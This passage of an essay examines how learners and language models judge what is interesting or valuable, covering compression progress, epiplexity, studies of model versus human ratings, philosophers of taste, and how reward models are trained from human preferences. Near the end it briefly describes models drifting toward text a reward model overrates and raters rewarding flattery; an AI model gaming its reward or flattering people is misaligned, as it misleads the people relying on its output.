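The code for the coin tosses never gets shorter. The learner already knows about repetition, so it can store the zeros in about 12 bits, most of which encode the number 1,000. The third sequence looks like coin tosses until the learner discovers the rule. After that, it needs to store only the three free digits in each of the 100 blocks, plus the rule, which the table leaves out. Only the third sequence is interesting, and only until the learner has learned its rule. If the learner then meets another sequence built on the same rule, the code length is 300 bits from the start, so the learner can make no more progress.

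Schmidhuber wanted to use this quantity to guide agents, which are programs that learn by acting and receiving rewards. An agent may go a long time without any reward for its main task, so developers often add one for curiosity. A simple version rewards the agent whenever its predictions fail, which sends it towards unfamiliar places. But if one of those places has a television showing static, the agent can never predict the next frame, so it keeps earning the reward by staying there. Researchers call this the noisy television problem.

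Schmidhuber's 1990 design rewarded prediction error, and in 1991 he switched to rewarding improvement in the predictor. An agent rewarded for improvement should move on from static, which it can't learn to predict, and from a dark room, where it has nothing left to learn. It has to spend some time on the static to find out that it isn't improving. It must also measure its progress on new frames, because it could overfit the old ones and only appear to improve. An agent that gives up on whatever it hasn't yet learned to predict will sometimes miss a regularity that it could have found with more effort.

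### Epiplexity

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, asked how much structure a learner with limited computing time can extract from a body of data. They called the answer "epiplexity", short for epistemic complexity. To define it, they consider every program *P* that can assign probabilities to the data *X* within a time limit *T*, and pick the one that makes this total smallest:

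|*P*| + E[log₂ 1/*P*(*X*)]

The first term is the length of the program in bits. The second is the average number of bits it takes to record the data with the program's help. For the best program, the first term is the epiplexity, and the second measures what still looks random to a learner with that much time. For coin tosses, the best program treats all strings as equally likely. It is very short, so the epiplexity is close to zero and nearly all the information counts as random. For a string that alternates between 0 and 1, both terms are tiny.

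The time limit changes the result for pseudorandom numbers, which a computer generates from a short starting value by a fixed procedure. Their Kolmogorov complexity is low because the procedure and the starting value describe them completely. But if the usual assumptions of cryptography hold, no efficient learner can detect the pattern in numbers from a good generator, so epiplexity counts them as noise.

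Nobody can search through all possible programs, so Finzi and colleagues train neural networks and estimate epiplexity from how the loss falls. Their simpler estimate is the area between the loss curve and its final level. Suppose the loss falls steadily from 5 bits per example to 2 over 10,000 examples and then stays there. The area is ½ × 3 × 10,000, or 15,000 bits. The loss never falls on pure noise, so the area is zero. It might fall from 5 bits to 0 within ten examples on a trivial pattern, which gives an area of 25 bits. Schmidhuber's measure gives the speed of learning at one moment, whereas this area adds up the learning over all of training. The area is a rough estimate, but it mostly ranks datasets in the same order as Finzi and colleagues' more rigorous method.

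The researchers tried the measure on cellular automata, rows of cells that are each on or off. A fixed rule sets each cell's next state from its current state and those of its two neighbours. They trained language models to predict a row of 64 cells after 48 steps. Under rule 15, which produces a simple repeating pattern, the models learned the task almost at once. Under rule 30, which produces apparent chaos, they made no progress. Under rule 54, which produces moving shapes that collide in regular ways, the loss kept falling slowly. Only rule 54 had high epiplexity, although all three rules are equally short.

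The amount of structure to learn also depends on the learner's resources. When the researchers gave a model enough computation to work through the intermediate steps, the epiplexity of rule 54 suddenly dropped. The model had probably learned to run the rule and no longer needed information about the shapes. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026), which applies the idea to markets, similarly argues that a program learning from simulated crises may have very little left to learn from the simulated prices if it is given the simulator's code.

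An experiment with chess suggests that data with higher epiplexity can teach a network more useful things. Finzi and colleagues trained some networks on games written as a list of moves followed by the final position, and others on the same games with the final position first. Putting the position first gave the data higher epiplexity, presumably because a network then has to work out how the game could have reached that position. After further training, both groups solved chess puzzles equally well, but the networks trained with the position first were much better at estimating which side was ahead. Finzi and colleagues stress, however, that epiplexity measures the amount of structure regardless of its content, and that a network may learn a great deal that is irrelevant to a given task.

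### Learnable but trivial

All four proposals give low scores to both noise and monotony. Cases in between are harder.

A learner can pick up a telephone directory's layout, alphabetical order, common surnames and area codes, but the remaining digits are noise to it. Compression progress and epiplexity would therefore both be modest, which seems right as a measure of how interesting the directory is to read. But neither measure captures why people keep a directory, which is to look up the digits they can't work out from a name.

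Wallpaper presents the opposite problem. Suppose a black-and-white design repeats a motif of 5,000 dots 200 times, for a million dots in total. A learner that hasn't noticed the repetition needs a million bits to store the design, and one that has noticed needs little more than 5,000. The progress is about 995,000 bits, compared with 700 for the unfamiliar rule in the table. Schmidhuber could fairly reply that any experienced learner knows about repetition and would soon be bored by a single wallpaper. But suppose the agent's television stops showing static and shows a new motif every minute, each with some small regularity of its own. An agent that seeks compression progress could go on watching for as long as it kept learning new regularities.

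A theorem can be true but pointless, such as one that lists the second million digits of pi. A learner that didn't recognise the digits would need about 3.3 million bits to store them, while one that did would need only a short program. Schmidhuber writes that an unusually large breakthrough in compression deserves to be called a discovery, and by Bennett's measure the digits may be deep, but few mathematicians would care about the list.

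These measures count structure regardless of its purpose. Schmidhuber explicitly leaves out pleasure from other sources, such as a song that reminds someone of a first kiss. In a 2013 talk, *Computation and Civilization*, Bennett asked whether the theory of computation could supply a criterion of cultural value that isn't centred on human beings. None of these measures is such a criterion. They are better than frequency at identifying what a learner can learn from. But a defender of the objection can extend premise 2 to cover them, because learnable structure doesn't show whether a pattern matters to people either.

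The same gap appears in research on open-endedness, a system's ability to keep producing new things indefinitely. *Why Greatness Cannot Be Interpolated* (Budd and Scarfe, 2026) describes a formal definition by Tim Rocktäschel's team at Google DeepMind. It requires a system's products to become harder to predict for an observer who has stopped learning, and easier to predict for one who has seen more of the earlier products. Ever more elaborate wallpaper patterns could meet both conditions without being interesting. The paper also reports the computer scientist Kenneth Stanley's argument that the steps towards an important result often look nothing like the result. YouTube, for example, started as a video dating site. If Stanley is right, an inventor can't choose each step by its likely final value and needs some sense of which steps are interesting in themselves.

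### From hand-written rules to language models

Some researchers have tried to build a human sense of what is interesting directly into programs. In 1976 Douglas Lenat described AM, a program that explored mathematics without a fixed goal. It started with about a hundred elementary concepts, mostly about sets, and some 250 rules of thumb for forming new concepts and scoring how interesting they were. One rule was to look at extreme cases. AM applied it to how many divisors numbers have and arrived at the primes, which have only two. AM also arrived at Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes.

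AM seemed to show that a program could recognise what was worth pursuing. But in 1984 Graeme Ritchie and Keith Hanna argued that Lenat's written account didn't match the program, so readers couldn't tell how much of the success came from the general rules he described. In the same year Lenat and John Seely Brown explained AM's success by how it stored concepts, as short programs in the language Lisp. Lisp was so well suited to elementary mathematics that small changes to these programs often produced another meaningful concept. AM ran out of good ideas as it moved away from its starting point, where the rules worked best.

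Whichever explanation is right, AM's standards of interest came from Lenat. Mishra, Machino and colleagues note in *A Matter of Interest* (2025) that later systems for mathematical discovery also relied on hand-written rules, often hundreds of them, which made the systems hard to extend to new areas.

*OMNI* (2023) replaced such rules with a language model. An agent can have endless tasks that are learnable but not worth learning, so the system asks the language model which of them are interesting and trains the agent on those. This relies on the premise that a model trained on a vast amount of human writing has picked up some of what people find interesting, even if nobody can define it.

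A successor, *OMNI-EPIC* (2024), also has a language model invent the tasks and write their code. The model sees only a few earlier tasks when inventing a new one, because the full archive is too long for it to read. In a separate step, a model compares the new task with the most similar ones in the archive and decides whether it is novel, surprising or worthwhile enough to keep. This separates producing from choosing, much as Elton did, and relies on the observation that models can often recognise a good solution more easily than they can produce one. Both systems assume that what the language model rates as interesting resembles what people find interesting.

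### How people and models rate mathematical problems

Mishra and colleagues tested this assumption for mathematical problems. They recruited 63 people with some college mathematics, who each rated ten problems from 0 to 100 for interest and for difficulty. Most of the problems came from American school competitions or were variants the researchers wrote. Twelve language models, including GPT-5 and o3, rated the same problems 20 times each.

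The researchers compared average ratings using R², the share of the variation in one set of ratings that the other accounts for. For interest, the R² between the models' ratings and people's ranged from about 0.48 to 0.78. When the researchers repeatedly divided the people into two random halves, the R² between the halves averaged 0.72. The best models therefore predicted the average rating about as well as another group of people would. A model can score above 0.72 because its ratings are compared with the average for the whole group, which is less noisy than the average for half of it. But there were only 18 problems, and one was "What is 28 + 13?", included as an example of a dull problem. A few problems that are this easy to judge can raise R² considerably.

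The models also seemed to confuse interest with difficulty. The R² between a person's ratings of interest and difficulty averaged 0.47, while for most of the models it was above 0.8, and for o3 it was 0.96. Some of this gap may come from the method, because averaging 20 answers from a model removes random variation that remains in one person's ten ratings. Still, a judge that treats hard problems as interesting would overrate problems that are laborious but dull. When Mishra and colleagues surveyed 48 contestants at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, the reasons they chose most often for finding a problem interesting included a simple, elegant statement and a solution that needs no sophisticated techniques.

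People disagreed about which problems were interesting, and most models did not reproduce this disagreement. The researchers measured how far, on average, a model's ratings of a problem would have to move to match the spread of people's ratings. The distance between two halves of the human group was 9.5 points. GPT-5's distance from the human ratings was 21.2 points, and that of the much smaller Mistral 7B was 12.4. Mistral's lower distance may be partly due to chance variation in its answers, which can give ratings the same spread as people's without reflecting any difference in taste. Its distance rose to 19.0 when the researchers lowered the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words.

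The result most relevant to creative work comes from problems that the models wrote themselves. Three models produced 90 problems, and the researchers removed the invalid ones by hand. A new group of 30 people, who didn't know where the problems came from, rated them about 59 to 63 on average, with no significant difference between the three models. These people didn't rate any human-written problems, so the scores don't show whether models or people write better ones.

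The models were much worse at predicting these ratings. The best reached a correlation of 0.34, an R² of about 0.11, which could have been due to chance. Models that had agreed well with people about human-written problems were no more likely to agree with them about the new ones. One possible reason is that competition problems, and people's discussions of them, are common in training data, while the new problems were unfamiliar. Another is that every new problem was meant to be interesting, so the set had no obviously dull problem, such as 28 + 13, for the models to rate low.

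## Value and taste: what a judge of them must be able to do

Mishra and colleagues used people's average ratings as the standard for how interesting a problem is. According to premise 3, social groups settle value by negotiation, and a network takes no part in that negotiation. If so, average ratings may not work as a standard for value. Whether this also stops a network from judging value depends on what judging involves. Three abilities are easy to confuse: predicting what a community will approve, judging well by the community's standards, and caring about the result.

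Suppose a poetry prize has gone year after year to former pupils of the jury's chairman, although the rules mention only skill with language and freshness of thought. A bookmaker who knows this can predict the winner without reading the poems. Someone who judges well by the prize's stated rules would ignore who taught whom, and might choose a poem that the jury will pass over. A reader whom one of the poems helped through a bereavement may care deeply which poem wins, yet be poor at both predicting and judging. Predicting, judging and caring often go together in people, but an argument that a network lacks one of them doesn't show that it lacks the others.

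### Two meanings of "negotiated"

Boden's claim about negotiation applies to science as well as art. Even the discovery of dinosaurs took many years of negotiation, Boden writes, before an international group of scientists agreed on what, if anything, they had discovered. Artistic values are less stable still. In *Creativity and artificial intelligence*, Boden points out that people ignored or criticised even Bach, Mozart and Donne in certain periods, and that some changes in taste are as unpredictable as the fashion for wearing baseball caps back to front.

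The claim that groups negotiate value can mean either that a group has to argue before it recognises an idea's worth, or that the idea has no worth until the group agrees that it does. One of Boden's own examples, the physician Ignaz Semmelweis, fits only the first meaning. Other doctors reviled him for saying that they could prevent childbed fever by washing their hands. His idea would have been worthless at the time if their opinion had determined its value, even though hand-washing would have saved their patients.

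Neither meaning supports the objection. If agreement creates value, anyone who correctly predicts the agreement knows what the work is worth. If agreement only recognises value, the group can be wrong, and an outsider may notice what it has missed. A defender could reply that value depends on the agreement people would reach in the long run. That position is better, but it makes value hard for everyone to judge, including the people negotiating it.

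Oleinik blurs the same distinction when he uses the Thomas theorem to argue that wide acceptance makes a similarity more likely to be both valid and valuable. The theorem is only that beliefs have real consequences. If enough depositors believe a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and the bank fails. Fashions and auction prices work partly this way, so the theorem is somewhat relevant to whether a metaphor is valuable. It is much less relevant to whether a similarity is valid, because the doctors' shared belief about hand-washing didn't make that belief true.

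In 1785, the Marquis de Condorcet gave a better reason to trust a majority. Suppose each of 101 people has a 60% chance of correctly telling a valid similarity from an accidental one, and they decide independently. The majority will then be right about 98% of the time. But if each person has only a 40% chance, the majority will be right about 2% of the time. The result also depends on independence, which people lose if they all had the same teachers or persuaded one another. Condorcet's argument supports collecting many separate opinions, and gives no special authority to negotiation.

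### Learning from the record

People can predict what a group will value without taking part in the negotiation, so the objection is wrong to assume that only participants can know how it will turn out. A literary agent can learn what readers in a foreign country buy, and a historian can learn what would have pleased an Elizabethan court. Both rely on records of past negotiations, such as reviews, prizes, sales figures, rejection letters and, in science, citations. A network can train on the same records, so it may be able to judge value even though groups negotiate it.

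Boden thinks a program can criticise its own work only if its programmers can express the relevant values clearly enough to build them in. Her *Can computer models help us to understand human creativity?* (National Humanities Center, 2010) describes programs that evolve pictures by randomly changing their own rules. The changes are easy to produce, but a person has to choose the best pictures in each generation because nobody can state what makes them good. Biochemists can let similar programs do the choosing when designing drug molecules, because the criteria are clearer.

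This was a fair account of programs that depend on hand-written standards. A network trained on preference data needs only examples of the standard in use, not a statement of it. Boden describes an experiment that had already suggested this. Kim Binsted, one of the programmers of the punning program JAPE, tested its riddles on children. They generally found jokes from published joke books funnier, but the difference disappeared when riddles from JAPE's least successful recipes were left out. Removing those riddles required only a record of which recipes had done badly, not a definition of funniness. It also made the comparison fairer, since joke-book authors leave out their failures too.

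### Hume's qualified critics

In the eighteenth century, many people thought that nobody could teach or test taste. Burke, in *Essay On Taste*, reports the common opinion that taste is "too volatile to endure even the chains of a definition". He disagrees, arguing that people share some principles of judgement and feeling, since otherwise they could hardly deal with one another in ordinary life.

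David Hume argues in *Of the Standard of Taste* that some judgments of art are better than others, even though every feeling about a work seems equally correct if beauty exists only in the mind of the person who perceives it. He notes that nobody takes seriously a reader who ranks the minor poet John Ogilby with Milton. Hume's explanation is that certain qualities in objects are naturally suited to please people, though illness, haste, prejudice or lack of practice can keep people from feeling that pleasure. For him, the rules of art are general observations about what has pleased people in different countries and ages. Homer meets this standard because readers in Paris and London still admired him two thousand years after readers in Athens and Rome did.

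Hume says that a good critic needs "delicacy", the ability to detect small ingredients in a mixture. He illustrates it with a story from *Don Quixote* in which two of Sancho Panza's kinsmen taste a hogshead of wine. One says that it is good apart from a slight taste of leather, and the other that it is good apart from a slight taste of iron. Everybody laughs at them until someone empties the cask and finds an old key on a leather thong. A critic also needs practice, experience of comparing works, freedom from prejudice and good sense. For Hume, the standard of taste is the joint verdict of such critics.

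Neural networks are well suited to much of this. If the rules of art come from observing what has pleased people, a network can in principle learn them from enough observations. Developers can test its delicacy by making small changes to a work and checking whether it detects them. It can also compare more works than any person can. Freedom from prejudice is harder, because the record a network learns from contains the prejudices of the people who made it. A network trained on the poetry prize's decisions would learn to favour the chairman's pupils.

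Defining a qualified critic is also a well-known problem. If qualified critics are the people who recognise good works, and good works are the ones they recognise, the definition is circular. Hume can partly escape this, because we can check whether a critic has delicacy or practice without first agreeing on which works are best. But his account still means that developers can't treat all verdicts alike. A network trained on everybody's votes learns what is popular, while one trained on the verdicts of qualified critics learns something closer to Hume's standard, if the critics are chosen well.

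### Kant's young poet

Immanuel Kant further supports the objection in his *Critique of the Power of Judgment* (1790). If a man says that Canary wine is pleasant, he should accept the correction that it is pleasant to him. But if he calls something beautiful, he claims that other people ought to agree, without predicting that they will. Kant also holds that no rule can prove the claim, and that the person making it must feel pleasure in the object himself.

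Kant imagines a young poet who is convinced that his poem is beautiful, although the public and his friends disagree. Later, when practice has sharpened his judgement, he changes his mind of his own accord. Kant thinks the poet would have had no taste of his own if he had simply deferred to the majority. Likewise, praise from a hundred people can't prove to a reader that a poem is beautiful if he doesn't find it so, though it may give him a reason to look again. By this standard, a network that only predicts other people's approval isn't exercising taste, however accurate its predictions are.

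But Kant doesn't support all of premise 3. He denies that a vote or a negotiation settles whether a poem is beautiful, so he rejects the first half of the premise. He also distinguishes the claim that people will approve of something from the claim that they should. A network trained to reproduce people's verdicts is trained to predict what they will approve of. Its verdicts may still match those of a person of taste as often as another such person's would, and that may be all a writer needs to choose between drafts.

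### Sibley on rules and examples

The British philosopher Frank Sibley made the best-known case against rules of taste in *Aesthetic Concepts* (1959). Anyone with normal eyesight can see that a vase is pale and has slender curves, but it takes taste to see that it is delicate. Sibley argues that no set of non-aesthetic features, such as colours and shapes, guarantees that an aesthetic term such as "delicate" applies. Another pale vase with slender curves may be insipid instead. But non-aesthetic features can sometimes rule a term out. A painting that consists only of a few bars of very pale blue and grey on a pale fawn background can't be garish, and we can know this without seeing it.

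If Sibley is right, nobody will ever write a complete set of rules for delicacy, and a program that depends on such rules will make mistakes. But a program might still be able to learn from examples. Sibley imagined a man without taste who observes carefully, forms generalisations and guesses intelligently. He accepted that this man might often say the right thing, but objected that the man could never be confident, because a slight change in an object might make his calculations wrong at any time.

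This is a good prediction of how a learned judge will fail. The invisible changes that Ilyas and colleagues made to photographs caused failures of this sort. But Sibley was thinking of generalisations that a person could formulate and apply, whereas a network can respond to combinations of features that nobody could list. He also held that aesthetic qualities depend on non-aesthetic ones, so two vases can't differ in delicacy unless they also differ in some non-aesthetic way. If he was right, a vase's delicacy is related to its visible features in a way that a network might learn, even if nobody can state it. Only testing can show whether a particular network has learned that relation or a rough substitute for it.

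### A jury that was wrong

Past verdicts are a poor guide when the standards behind them are about to change. In nineteenth-century Paris, a painter's career depended largely on the Salon, an official exhibition whose jury chose which works to show. In 1863 the jury rejected so many works that Napoleon III ordered a separate exhibition for them, where visitors laughed at Édouard Manet's *Le Déjeuner sur l'herbe*. Salon juries accepted some early pictures by the future Impressionists, including Claude Monet's *Camille* in 1866, but rejected his *Women in the Garden* the next year. In 1874 he and his friends held their own exhibition.

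If the juries up to 1866 had accepted, to use invented figures, 60% of smoothly finished pictures and 15% of those with rough, visible brushwork, a network trained on their decisions would learn to count visible brushwork heavily against a painting. Doing so would make its predictions more accurate on held-out decisions from the same years. The network would probably have rejected *Women in the Garden*, which would have been correct as a prediction of the jury's decision.

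Later verdicts could correct the network, but only after people had changed their minds. A judge could have helped Monet in 1867 only by seeing the merit of his work while most recorded verdicts were still unfavourable. A few people managed this. The novelist Émile Zola praised *Camille* in a newspaper review in 1866, and wrote in the same series that a place in the Louvre was waiting for Manet, whose *Olympia* went there in 1907. The landscape painter Charles-François Daubigny argued for the younger artists as a member of the jury, and resigned in 1870 when his colleagues rejected Monet.

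In his 1876 pamphlet *The New Painting*, the critic Edmond Duranty explained what these admirers saw in the pictures. He credited the painters with discovering that strong sunlight bleaches colours and draws them together. Many jurors also valued truth to nature, so Duranty was in effect using a standard they accepted to defend pictures that broke their rule about finish. Hume recommends silencing a bad critic in the same way, by showing him a principle of art, illustrating it with works whose effect he admits to feeling, and then proving that it applies to the work in dispute.

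Duranty could therefore separate a deeper standard from a convention that usually went with it. A network trained only on acceptances and rejections would struggle to do this if most truthful pictures in its data were also smooth. It would need examples of pictures that had one quality without the other. The Salon had shown at least one, John Constable's *The Hay Wain*, which won a gold medal there in 1824 despite its broken touches of paint. A network that had also learned from reviews, letters and old disputes between critics would have had more such examples, and some of the arguments that people drew from them. We can't know whether it would have applied them to Monet, but nothing about learning from examples rules it out.

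The critics who were right also benefit from hindsight. Zola's praise of Manet is famous because Manet became famous, and few people remember the critics who were equally enthusiastic about painters now forgotten. Zola's motives were also mixed. He had been friends with Paul Cézanne since their schooldays, which a strict follower of Hume would count as a source of prejudice. In 1896 he looked back on the movement with disappointment. Measuring a critic's foresight requires counting the failures as well as the successes. The same is true of a network, but a current language model was also trained on a century of praise for Monet, so asking it whether *Women in the Garden* is any good mostly tests its recall.

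### Predicting a verdict and taking part in it

A network that predicts critical opinion perfectly hasn't helped to form it, just as a pollster who predicts an election perfectly hasn't voted in it. Participants in an argument about art give reasons, answer objections and sometimes change one another's minds. Learning from records doesn't address this part of premise 3, which matters most when standards are changing, because the participants change them.

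In *Developing Creativity*, Jennings argues that a creatively autonomous system must evaluate work for itself and change its standards without explicit direction. He adds that, paradoxically, a system can gain this independence only within a society of other creators and critics. Oleinik cites Boden's remark that the values in almost all creative programs are "frozen". A network whose weights stay fixed after training is frozen in roughly this sense. Instructions or arguments in a request can change its verdicts, but the change doesn't last beyond the conversation unless someone trains the network again.

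Yet taking part also depends on whether other people will listen. The composer David Cope spent 25 years building a database of musical features for Emmy, his program for composing in the styles of Bach, Chopin and others. Boden reports that he destroyed the database in 2005, partly because many people dismissed the pieces once they knew a program had composed them, and some refused even to hear them. Excluding a machine from the negotiation in this way doesn't show that it judges badly. Boden thinks the ultimate vindication for a creative program would be to come up with ideas that at first puzzle or repel us, and then to persuade us that they are valuable, and a program that could do this would be taking part in the negotiation.

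Premise 4 requires less. Like van Gogh, a novelist working alone has only her own estimate of what is good. A network that had learned from records to estimate this as reliably could do that particular job without ever having joined the conversation.

### Stakes and intention

Some writers think machines lack the concern needed to judge value. The philosopher Sean Dorrance Kelly, who discussed Schoenberg in MIT Technology Review, argues that a great artist changes people's sense of what matters, which a machine that merely produces new sounds doesn't do. Bozenhard, in *Criss-Crossing Creativity*, quotes his conclusion that human creative achievement "will not succumb to advances in artificial intelligence" as an example of a widespread belief that recent systems have put in doubt.

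The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang makes the more practical argument that art results from a great many choices in *Why A.I. Isn't Going to Make Art* (New Yorker, 2024). A writer makes about 10,000 choices in a 10,000-word story, while someone who types a 100-word request makes about 100, and the program has to fill in the rest from what other writers have done. Chiang also argues that using language requires an intention to communicate, and that a language model has no such intention. The psychologist Mark Runco, in *AI can only produce artificial creativity* (2023), accepts that a machine's output can be original and effective but denies that the machine has the authenticity and intrinsic motivation of a creative person. De Pisapia and Rastelli, in *Creativity as an information-based process* (2022), are more sympathetic to machine creativity but conclude that describing creativity as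 information processing leaves out what it is like to be creative.

These are reasons not to call a machine "creative" or an "artist", but they are much weaker reasons to doubt that it can tell a good story from a bad one. A wine buyer who no longer enjoys wine after 30 years in the trade can still detect notes of leather and iron and choose wines her customers like. An editor who is bored by romances can learn to pick out the good ones. If taste is the ability to tell better from worse where no rule settles the matter, both of them have it without being moved by what they judge.

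A defender of the argument from stakes might answer that the wine buyer's palate depends on the years when she was learning her trade and did enjoy wine. People may well acquire taste through pleasure, but that doesn't show it's the only way, just as blind people can learn a city's streets without seeing them. Kant would object that a judgement of beauty has to rest on the judge's own pleasure. On his view, the bored wine buyer reports what deserves to please others without making a judgement of taste herself, though her customers would still have no reason to look for another buyer.

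Chiang's point about choices applies more strongly to a writer who accepts a program's first draft than to one who rejects 99 drafts, as Brian Eno rejected most of the music he made. If a network does the rejecting, Chiang can say that nobody intended the result, but that doesn't show that the network chose the wrong draft.

Concern may still improve judgement indirectly. Hume warns that a "flutter or hurry of thought" accompanies the first reading of any work, and he advises critics to go through it more than once and consider it in different lights. People who care about a puzzling picture go back to it, and Daubigny cared enough to give up his place on the jury. A network will reread a story as often as someone instructs it to, but it is less clear whether it could identify, unprompted, which strange and apparently failed works deserve another look. Concern may be most useful to human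 critics in helping them do this.

### How much taste people share

Premise 3 treats value as social, but part of each person's taste is private. Psychologists separate shared taste from private taste by asking many people to rate the same items, preferably twice. An item that nearly everyone rates highly reflects shared taste, while private taste shows up when one person consistently rates an item higher than others do. The second session helps researchers avoid mistaking inconsistency, where a person's rating changes between sessions, for private taste.

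In *Once More: Is Beauty in the Eye of the Beholder?* (2006), Johannes Hönekopp found that shared and private taste contributed about equally to judgements of how attractive faces are. Germine, Russell and colleagues (2015) compared private taste in faces between identical and fraternal twins, and concluded that it came mostly from individual experience rather than genes. Vessel, Maurer and colleagues (2018) found that people agreed more about faces and landscapes than about buildings and works of art. People therefore probably share less of their taste in art than in faces, though none of these studies included stories.

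A simple model shows what this means for a judge. Suppose that people's ratings are perfectly consistent, that a fraction *s* of the variation in them is shared, and that the shared and unshared parts both follow a bell curve. The correlation between two people's ratings is then *s*. The correlation between one person's ratings and the shared part is √*s*, which is higher. If two sets of ratings have a correlation of *r*, they agree on which of two randomly chosen items is better with probability ½ + arcsin(*r*)/π.

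| Shared part of taste | Two people agree | A perfect judge of shared taste agrees with one person |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 67% of pairs | 75% of pairs |
| 25% | 58% of pairs | 67% of pairs |

A judge that had learned only the preferences people share, and had none of its own, would therefore predict a stranger's choices better than another person who consulted his own taste, because that person's private preferences would introduce errors. This gives a network an advantage in predicting approval, and not caring about the works doesn't make its predictions less accurate. But even a perfect judge of this kind would mispredict the stranger's choice in about a quarter of pairs when half of taste is private, and in about a third when three-quarters of it is.

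Hume allowed for some of this variation. He thought a reader might prefer Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty, and that trying to argue him out of it would be pointless, since people naturally favour writers who suit their age and temperament. People don't negotiate such preferences as a group. A network would need a record of the reader's own choices to predict them, as would a friend choosing a book for him.

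## How human preferences become a learned score

A developer has to turn thousands of people's choices into something a training program can use, usually one number per text. Most reward models get this number from a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things by comparing them in pairs.

### From choices to scores

Suppose a developer has raters' choices between pairs of very short stories, each pair written to the same prompt. The developer takes a pre-trained language model, replaces the part that predicts the next word with one that outputs a single number, and adjusts the weights until the numbers fit the raters' choices. If *r*(A) is the number for story A, the Bradley–Terry model assumes that

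P(a rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*(A) − *r*(B)))

This is the sigmoid function again, applied to the gap between two scores. A gap of 0 means a 50% chance that a rater prefers A, a gap of 1 means 73% and a gap of 3 means 95%. Only gaps matter, so adding 10 to every score would not change these probabilities.

The loss is again −log *p*, where *p* is now the probability the formula gives the story the rater picked. If 70 out of 100 raters prefer A, the average loss is lowest when the formula gives A a probability of 0.7. That requires a score gap of ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85.

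Few pairs have 100 raters, and many have only one. The network therefore has to pool what it learns from similar pairs, which also lets it score a story nobody has rated.

### When readers disagree

Each story gets only one score, so the formula treats disagreement as uncertainty about a ranking that everyone shares. Suppose half the readers like spare prose and prefer story A nine times in ten, while the other half like ornate prose and prefer story B nine times in ten. The score gap between A and B is ln 9, about 2.2, for the first half and −2.2 for the second. Together they pick each story half the time, so the learned gap is zero, the same as for two stories that nobody could tell apart. A record of who made each choice would distinguish the two cases, but the standard loss doesn't use it.

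A compromise can even score higher than each group's favourite. Suppose the readers of spare prose would score A at 2.2, a blander story C at 1.6 and B at 0, while the readers of ornate prose would score B at 2.2, C at 1.6 and A at 0. The first group prefers C to A 35% of the time and the second group 83% of the time, so C wins 59% of its comparisons with A, and likewise with B. That result suits a company that must send everyone the same story, but not a publisher looking for a book that some readers will love.

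Nathan Lambert, who has trained language models, thinks this happens in practice. In *Why AI writing is mid*, published in Interconnects, he argues that companies tune their models for the average user, although users disagree about what good writing is, and that combining their preferences suppresses quirks.

### Training a writer on the score

A developer can use the score for best-of-n selection, which leaves the writing model as it is. The alternative is to train the writing model so that high-scoring texts become more likely. A model trained only to raise the score might drift into strange text that the reward model happens to overrate, so developers usually add a penalty for moving away from the starting point. The training then tries to maximise

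average score − β × KL divergence

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of log(new probability / old probability) over the texts the new model writes. It is zero if the model hasn't changed, and β sets the penalty for each unit of divergence. In the ideal solution, each text's new probability is its old probability times e^(score/β), rescaled so that all the probabilities add up to 1.

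Suppose the starting model writes A and B equally often, and 70% of readers prefer A. With β = 1, the odds of A become 7 to 3, so the trained model writes A 70% of the time. With β = 0.2, the odds become (7/3)⁵, about 69 to 1, so it writes A almost 99% of the time, even though the reward model is accurate and only 70% of readers prefer A. Some developers skip the reward model and adjust the writing model directly on the pairs. This method, called direct preference optimisation (DPO), aims at the same solution.

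### What else enters the score

Raters' choices also reflect things they wouldn't defend as reasons. A longer answer can look more thorough, and fluent prose is easy to approve of at a glance. Lambert adds in an essay for Interconnects that companies often pay raters per item, so a rater earns less by spending longer on a rich or difficult text. He also mentions flattery, which raters may reward without meaning to.

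Hume advised critics to distrust their first reading, but raters in a hurry rely mostly on theirs. The Bradley–Terry formula can't correct for this, and testing the learned score on held-out choices made just as hastily won't reveal it.

### The bonus for familiar text

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, worked out what happens if raters also favour familiar text. Psychologists have long found that people tend to like things they have met before and things that are easy to take in. Zhang and colleagues call the resulting preference "typicality bias", and measure how typical a text is by its log-probability under a base model. Leaving out a noise term that cancels later, their reward is

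*r* = true quality + α × log(old probability)

where α is the strength of the bias. Putting this reward into the ideal solution multiplies the old probability by e^(true quality/β) and by e^((α/β) × log(old probability)). The second factor is just the old probability raised to the power α/β, so

new probability ∝ (old probability)^(1 + α/β) × e^(true quality/β)

For two equally good outputs, the last factor is the same and only the power matters. Suppose their probabilities start at 60% and 40%, and α/β is 4. The odds of 1.5 to 1 become 1.5⁵ to 1, or about 7.6 to 1, so the probabilities become about 88% and 12%. An output that started a tenth as likely as another equally good one would end up a hundred-thousandth as likely. The effect should be strongest in creative work, where a request can have many good answers and little but familiarity separates them.

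To estimate α, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers for both correctness and overall helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of answers with equal correctness ratings, the more typical answer tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. The estimate of α was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another. In four other datasets, the preferred answer was the more probable one in about 52% to 62% of pairs, depending on the dataset and base model. GPT-4 supplied the judgements in one of these four datasets, so not all of this is evidence about people.

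The estimates support the direction of the effect better than its size. Equally correct answers can differ in clarity, and a clear answer may be both more typical and more helpful. In addition, the formula uses the log-probability of the whole text, while the estimates use the average per token (a word or part of a word). For an answer of 200 tokens, a bonus of 0.57 on the average is a bonus of only about 0.003 on the total. If β were 0.1, a bonus of 0.57 would give a power of 6.7, while a bonus of 0.003 would give a power of 1.03, which would hardly change the 60% and 40% in the example.

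Training a model to imitate example answers can also make its writing more predictable. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (Nik Khah and Bahreini, 2026) followed two families of small open models through their training. After pre-training, the models first learned to imitate example answers and then learned from preferences. The researchers had the models write short stories at every stage and measured how surprising each word was to a base model from the other family. Surprise fell by 9% in one family and 25% in the other at the imitation stage, and didn't fall further when preference training began. But the stories did become more predictable to each family's own fully trained model after the preference stage, so that stage seems to have strengthened a house style.

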